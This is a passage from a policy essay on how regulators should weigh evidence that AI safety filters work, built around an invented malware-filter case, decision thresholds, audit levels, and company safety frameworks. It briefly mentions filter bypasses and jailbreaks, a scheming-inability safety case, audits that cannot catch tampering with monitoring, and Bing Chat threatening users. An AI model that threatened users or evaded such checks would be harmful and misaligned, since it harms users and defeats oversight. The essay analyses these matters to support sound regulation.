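| 2% of goals | 45% | 1.5 |
| 5% of goals | 13% | 5 |
| 10% of goals | 1.5% | 45 |

The preprint is strong evidence that the filter is not terrible, but weak evidence that it is as good as the vendor claims rather than half as good.

The regulator has to use judgement to set the ratios for the other documents. The ratio for the bug bounty depends on how hard people tried, and it is 1 if nobody competent took part. The bypass of version 2.1 should have a ratio below 1, because filters that have been bypassed before are more likely to have remaining holes. A ratio of 0.5 lowers the 86% to 75%, and a ratio of 0.2 lowers it to 55%. The starting odds matter just as much. Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, so a sceptical regulator might start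 at 1 to 9. The vendor's figure and the preprint would then give only 40%.

Track records would make these judgements less arbitrary. A regulator could record every vendor's claims and the results of later tests, and after some years calculate how often filters with a claimed 99% figure held up in those tests. Until then, it has to ask experts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried replacing the experts with language models, using a variation of the Delphi method for gathering expert estimates. This procedure is easier to repeat than a meeting of people, but a model may make the same mistake each time.

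Barrett and colleagues also found that combining many estimates can make almost any argument look weak. In a small part of a safety case, seven components all had to hold, so they needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% in the whole. They used two methods from Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases. One multiplies the confidences, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends, and the other adds up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because the resulting confidence falls as an argument grows and hardly depends on its content. They still recommend multiplying when several steps must all succeed, such as detecting an attack and then changing the system in time.

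Critics object that such numbers look more exact than the judgements behind them. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway write that they know of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. A technique's inventors usually supported it with one example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to several of these examples and got absurd results. In one, confidence that engineers had listed every hazard fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

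Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should first check that the argument is logically sound, and that this check would rule out that example before they calculated anything. They add that words can mislead too, as when American officials understood "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But they accept that numbers can also do harm, and cite the risk estimates NASA's managers relied on, which left out engineers' doubts about the space shuttle Challenger.

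The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* considered likelihood ratios but decided not to publish any, because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own thinking, but the outputs were not directly useful. Using the calculation as an aid to thinking seems right for the invented file too. In that calculation, the consultancy's report adds almost nothing and the bypass of version 2.1 matters a great deal. It would be much more honest for a regulator to publish the range from 40% to 86%, with the reasons for it, than to mislead people by publishing "86%" without the assumptions.

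### What existing schemes grade

Several groups have proposed schemes for evidence about AI, but a good grade means something different in each. Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including test results, expert opinion, formal proofs and data from real use. Their scheme doesn't rate how strong the evidence is, but a regulator can use it as a checklist to find what is missing. The invented file, for example, has no data on real misuse, so the regulator should ask the vendor for some.

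*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, grades how well a company describes its tests. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it partly does and none if it doesn't. A report on a weak test can therefore score well if it describes the test fully, while a report on a demanding government test would score badly if it kept the methods secret. The standard covers only tests of chemical and biological abilities. The three company reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* came out before the standard existed, so their gaps don't show that the companies ignored it.

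In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade how much an audit could have discovered, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ mainly in how far the auditors have to trust the company. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, led the work. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Can detect | Can't detect |
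|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps and dangers that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
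| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new ways of evading checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. The level describes the audit, not the product, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a safeguard is useless. A vendor that advertised its filter only as "audited to AAL-2" would leave out the audit's conclusion about whether the filter works.

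Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a system can change within days. This works well for favourable findings. But if unfavourable findings lapsed in the same way, the vendor in the invented file could erase the government's finding just by releasing version 2.2. A regulator could instead let favourable findings lapse after a major change but keep unfavourable ones until someone has tested the system again.

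Other schemes separate the relevance of evidence from its strength. Policy Atlas checks whether a document is relevant to the question before classifying it by type. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey citing 163 works, separates the directness of evidence from the level of outcome it concerns. World models predict what will happen if a robot or other system takes a certain action. Accurate predictions don't guarantee safe behaviour, because the system may still choose or carry out an action badly. In the invented file, the vendor's 10,000 requests are direct evidence, but only of a surrogate outcome.

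Srivastava and Sah ask whether the evidence is good enough for a particular decision. They list six properties it should have, including being current and verifiable by outsiders. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. One randomised its rollout, recorded when doctors overruled the system and monitored its errors. The other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can justify keeping the system. Srivastava and Sah don't provide a way to calculate their confidence score, so the scheme is more useful for planning what evidence to collect than for grading evidence already collected.

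### Expert panels

A regulator could also ask a panel to weigh the evidence. The best-known panel in this field produces the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts on the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the experts choose sources for originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views, and don't require peer review. By those criteria, the preprint in the invented file might qualify, but the product page would not.

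Bommasani, who contributed to the report, considers it the best available synthesis of evidence but thinks no established body is responsible for forming a scientific consensus. The essay proposes that the NeurIPS conference take on this role, starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers. The proposal is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for likelihood and record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

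Some researchers will object that the conference should stay out of policy, or that the field is too divided to agree. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on what to measure. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, but argues that conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Those rules would need to be strict if the panel's conclusions affected which companies could sell their safeguards. He also acknowledges that seeking consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

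The IPCC reports roughly every five years, so a panel working at a similar pace would be too slow to assess each new version of a filter. It could instead settle questions that arise in every case, such as how much a test on a fixed list should count, or when two tests overlap too much to count as separate evidence. The regulator's staff could then apply the answers to each version.

A panel's agreement can also mislead, just as the consultancy's report can. If ten experts have read the same preprint, their ten opinions rest on one set of data. They may also copy one another once the discussion starts. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case recommends that reviewers assess the evidence individually before discussing it. If a panel published those first assessments, a regulator could see how much its members had agreed before they met.

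## How strong the evidence must be before a government acts

For the invented malware filter, the probability that the vendor's claim about professional attackers is true ranged from 40% to 86%, depending on the assumptions. To act on that range, a regulator also has to decide how sure it needs to be, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A 14% chance that a safeguard is inadequate might be acceptable if the safeguard blocks spam, but not if it stops people from growing a pathogen. GRADE panels similarly rate the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation.

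### A rule for when to act

Suppose a regulator has to choose between withdrawing a chatbot until its safeguard improves and leaving it on the market. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes:

| | Safeguard is adequate | Safeguard is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator acts | Needless cost *C* | No mistake |
| Regulator doesn't act | No mistake | Avoidable loss *L* |

*C* is what users and the company lose when the regulator withdraws a product that was safe enough. *L* is the harm the regulator would have prevented by withdrawing an unsafe product, minus the cost of withdrawing it.

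If *p* is the probability that the safeguard is inadequate, the average loss is (1 − *p*) × *C* from acting and *p* × *L* from not acting. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

> act when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 9, the regulator should act once the probability exceeds 10%, and if they are equal, once it exceeds 50%. Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate the absolute size of either.

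The same rule can require near-certainty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only if it is more than about 91% sure of guilt. A university that wants to punish a student for using AI should probably set its threshold nearer to 91% than to 10%.

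For the malware filter, *p* is between 14% and 60%. If *L* is nine times *C*, the regulator should act at either end of the range, so its staff don't need to settle the starting odds. If *L* equals *C*, it should act at 60% but not at 14%. The disagreement about *p* affects the decision only if *L* is between about two-thirds of *C* and six times *C*.

### Unknown costs and enormous losses

One objection is that nobody knows *C* or *L*, and sometimes nobody knows *p* either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This problem is serious for predictions about future systems, but less serious for the probability that a particular filter is inadequate,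 because testers can attack the filter and count its failures. The harm from those failures, however, may depend on events that have never happened.

A regulator who refuses to estimate the costs still makes a choice that depends on them. Leaving the product on the market when *p* is 14% makes sense only if *L* is less than about six times *C*. Writing this down gives the company, its users and the public a specific number to dispute, though the number may still be wrong.

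A second objection is that a large enough *L* justifies anything. If *L* is a million times *C*, the regulator should act whenever the probability exceeds one in a million. Almost any allegation would meet that standard, and a regulator who followed it would withdraw every powerful model on the market.

*L* includes only the loss that the action would prevent. Suppose an attack would do a million times as much harm as needlessly withdrawing a model, but withdrawal would reduce the chance of an attack by only one in 10,000 because attackers could easily turn to other models. *L* is then about 100 times *C*, and the threshold is about 1%. This is also why capability gain matters so much when someone reports a bypass.

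Acting can also cause large losses. Withdrawing a model might leave defenders unable to find a dangerous software flaw in time, or push its users to a rival with weaker safeguards. A regulator who counts unlikely disasters in *L* has to count them in *C* too. This makes the rule less extreme but doesn't fully answer the objection. When both numbers rest mostly on guesses about rare disasters, a small change in either guess can reverse the decision, so a regulator should look for an action that depends less on them.

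### Temporary measures and further tests

Making a measure temporary does not by itself lower the strength of evidence it needs. A one-month suspension costs less than a one-year suspension, but it also prevents less harm. If the cost and the harm prevented both accumulate evenly over time, *C* and *L* each fall to a twelfth, and the threshold stays the same.

The threshold for delaying a release is lower when the release is irreversible. Suppose *C* and *L* are equal over a year, and a one-month test would reveal whether a safeguard is adequate. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the regulator can allow the release and withdraw the model if the safeguard fails the test. Delaying the release for the test is then worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 50%. If the company publishes the model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. The harm from a needless delay is still *C*/12, but a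 justified delay now prevents the whole year's loss, *L*. The threshold falls to (1/12) / (1/12 + 1), or about 8%.

A similar argument applies to a hosted model if a single early attack could do most of the damage. But the regulator then has to argue that the harm would come early, not just call the measure "precautionary".

The regulator can also estimate how much a test is worth. If *C* and *L* are both 1 and *p* is 40%, leaving the product alone has an average loss of 0.4. A test that always gave the right answer would remove that loss, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 0.4 for it. Real tests are worth less because they are less reliable. For the invented filter, having the government laboratory try its old bypass on version 2.3 would probably cost very little compared with either mistake.

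A test helps a regulator decide only if some possible result would change the decision. If *L* is nine times *C*, and the best result the laboratory could get would lower *p* from 40% to 30%, the regulator should act without waiting. Vendors who ask for more research before the government acts should therefore be able to say what result would settle the matter, as should officials who want to keep a restriction in place while research continues.

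### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have been having a more general version of this argument since 2024. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors said that scientific understanding should inform AI policy. If policymakers want to adopt "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks involved should meet a high standard. The argument seems to run as follows:

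1. Highly committal policies do a lot of damage if they turn out to be mistaken.
2. Weak evidence often turns out to be wrong.
3. Governments should therefore have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt such a policy to reduce it.

Under the threshold rule, this is correct if "highly committal" means that *C* is large compared with *L*, but it doesn't follow if *L* is larger than *C*. The group also asked for research on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. That research would help estimate *L*.

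Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can keep governments ignorant. Their argument has four steps:

1. The evidence about AI risks systematically leaves some of them out.
2. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect those risks, and companies can take advantage of the delay.
3. Some rules produce evidence at little cost.
4. A lack of evidence is therefore a reason to adopt those rules now.

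The argument for the first premise uses examples of several gaps in the evidence. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers couldn't learn from the mistake. Some harms are also hard to study. For example, developers can easily train a model to avoid openly insulting a group, but models trained this way still show subtler biases. And a system can work well until it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful flights.

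These examples show that the evidence is incomplete, but not that it always understates the danger. Companies have reasons to play risks down, but researchers and evaluators can attract attention and funding with alarming results. The premise is strongest for facts that only companies hold, because outsiders don't have the information to correct the companies' account.

The second premise rests largely on history. Casper and colleagues describe how industries used calls for more research to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof was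 "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the government had strong evidence, which the tobacco industry refused to accept. This case is a reason to set the standard of evidence in advance, so that nobody can keep raising it, but it doesn't show that governments should act on weak evidence. The warnings also proved right in all four cases, so finding out how often early action is worthwhile would require including warnings that proved wrong.

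Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't list. A note was later added to the article saying that some affiliations were missing, and several authors have since listed theirs in print. It is fair to criticize the omission, but it doesn't affect whether the article's argument is sound.

### Process rules and substantive rules

The third premise depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process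 rules sooner.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, report serious incidents, have outsiders assess the risks, and document their security measures and shutdown procedures. They could also protect whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions covered in the paper fully required independent risk assessments.

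Voluntary documentation isn't enough. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that looks hard for faults in its safeguards and records them may therefore be worse off than one that never looks. If every company has to keep records, and courts can compare those records, careful companies no longer have this disadvantage.

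Whether a process rule needs less evidence than a substantive one depends on how much harm it prevents as well as how much it costs. Suppose *C* and *L* are equal for withdrawing a model, so the threshold is 50%. If a disclosure rule costs a hundredth as much and prevents a tenth as much harm, its threshold is about 9%. If nobody reads the disclosures and the rule prevents only a thousandth as much harm, its threshold is about 91%, so it needs stronger evidence than the withdrawal does. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, which assumes that someone will make good use of the information.

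The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that measures that are costly or hard to undo require stronger evidence, and both want policy to produce evidence. The 2024 article called for registration, testing, incident reports and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in any of them. Supporters of the high standard have since made more specific proposals. They want governments to require major companies to disclose their safety practices and to protect outside researchers from legal threats. Like the other side, they cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings.

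The main remaining disagreement is about compulsion. Supporters of the high standard would give companies incentives to test their models before release, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require independent assessments. The two sides also classify policies differently. A one-week suspension is substantive but involves little commitment, whereas a licensing system based on documents and tests is mostly procedural but could be very hard to repeal. Commitment seems the better guide because it is closer to what *C* measures.

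A politician can insist on evidence for AI policy and still support disclosure rules. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage risks.

### Who has to prove it

A threshold helps only when there is evidence to compare with it. When there is little or none, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

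Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, normally with controlled trials. Most other products go on sale without approval, and a regulator or an injured customer has to prove that something is wrong with them. A lack of evidence therefore keeps a new drug off the market but leaves most other products on it.

Requiring the regulator to prove that a safeguard is inadequate works badly when the company controls the evidence. The regulator can't show that a filter is inadequate if only the company has the logs, and a company that never tests its filter has nothing damaging to hand over. Giving the company the burden of proof gives it a reason to run tests, but also a reason to show only the successful ones. The rule would therefore have to require companies to disclose unfavourable tests too, as the FDA's does when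 it collects the plans and results of drug trials.

Requiring medicine-style approval for every update to an AI safeguard would work poorly, because companies replace safeguards much faster than researchers can finish trials. An approval system could cover the first release of a much more capable model, major changes to its safeguards and any release of its weights. For smaller updates, the company could keep the evidence ready for inspection. The FTC's order against Workado already works somewhat like this. It requires the company to have reliable evidence before making a claim, but not to get approval.

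British politicians are now arguing about how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called in early December for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She also pointed out that the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, while Britain's AI Security Institute receives £80 million.

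Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law requiring such tests. Most advanced models come from the United States and China, and he argued that a law passed by Britain alone could cut the country off from them, including those it needs for defence. In terms of the threshold rule, he thinks *C* is large. He may be right about a small market with unusually strict rules, but the leading American companies have kept selling in the EU under its AI law. *C* would depend on how long the tests took and whether companies could reuse them elsewhere.

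Companies currently judge most of their own evidence. OpenAI decided in September not to release a model called Astra 6.1 after internal tests showed that it didn't meet safety standards, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Cancels Release of Newest Model Due to Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. So a company can apply a standard to itself even when that means withholding a model. But a regulator can't tell from a single case whether the company would have made the same decision if a strong rival had been about to release a model.

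The burden of proof can fall on the AI developer rather than on the business that the public deals with. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee thinks responsibility should sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. A hospital that builds on another company's model can show how its staff use the model but not how well the supplier's filter withstands attack, so the supplier should have to prove that.

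### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

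Under the code, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous, which means they should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test with leaked training data would lack internal validity because its score wouldn't measure what it was supposed to. A test against amateurs would lack external validity if the risk came from professionals, a fault that GRADE users would call indirectness. Reproducibility requires enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Outside evaluators should also take part, with exceptions such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. The code gives regulators good grounds for rejecting a weak test, but it doesn't set a score that a safeguard must reach.

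California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write frameworks that promise little, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

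*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Policymakers face what the study calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check what the companies say.

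According to the Carnegie study, California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state must also decide how detailed the frameworks have to be. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, so a weak requirement in California could spread. The study discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

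Britain has no equivalent law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Three concern evidence: nobody has defined which risks are acceptable, nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently, and companies don't have to prove safety before release. The AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree to it, and it can't make a company act if their assessments differ.

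The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. That seems right, since *C* and *L* are partly political judgements and experts on filters have no special authority over them. Until someone has said what risk is acceptable, an independent tester can report how often a safeguard fails but not whether it is good enough. If lawmakers ask for "proof" of safety, they should say what would count as proof, because no company can prove that no bypass exists.

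Before the report came out, the committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) includes a suggested question about whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing. In December, the government's position was to seek international agreement first, although Business Quarter reports that it has kept the option of introducing protections before those talks finish.

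### What companies say would be enough

The EU and California both rely on companies' own frameworks, so it matters whether those frameworks specify what evidence would show that a safeguard is sufficient. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

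The scores on safeguards against misuse were especially low where a regulator would most need detail:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| A description in words of what the safeguards must achieve | 75% | OpenAI |
| A measurable level they must reach | 10% or less | – |
| Proof that they reach the required level | 25% | Six companies |
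| Verification by outsiders | 25% | OpenAI and G42 |
| A commitment to stop if they fall short | 50% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI |

A score of 25% means the framework covers the point only partly and with little detail. Both companies with the top score for outside verification kept the right to decide whether to use it. Meta's framework referred to reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining the term.

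None of the companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm, which is something like *L*, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it didn't say how high *p*, the probability of such harm, would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable.

The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not how well the companies protect people. A careful company with a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment. Regulators still need the information in the scores, because laws that treat these frameworks as commitments depend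 on their contents.

Stelling and colleagues suggest "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of the measurable level they were looking for. That would improve on "moderate", but it leaves out most of what makes a claim testable, so a company could meet the limit by testing against a list of old prompts.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also allowed the companies to consider what their competitors were doing. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's model would then add little risk. For a single company, that reasoning is consistent with the threshold rule, because strengthening one model's safeguards prevents little harm when attackers can use another. But if every company reasons this way, they can all weaken their safeguards. A government that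 can set a requirement for all of them can prevent much more harm than any one company, so it may be justified in acting on weaker evidence.
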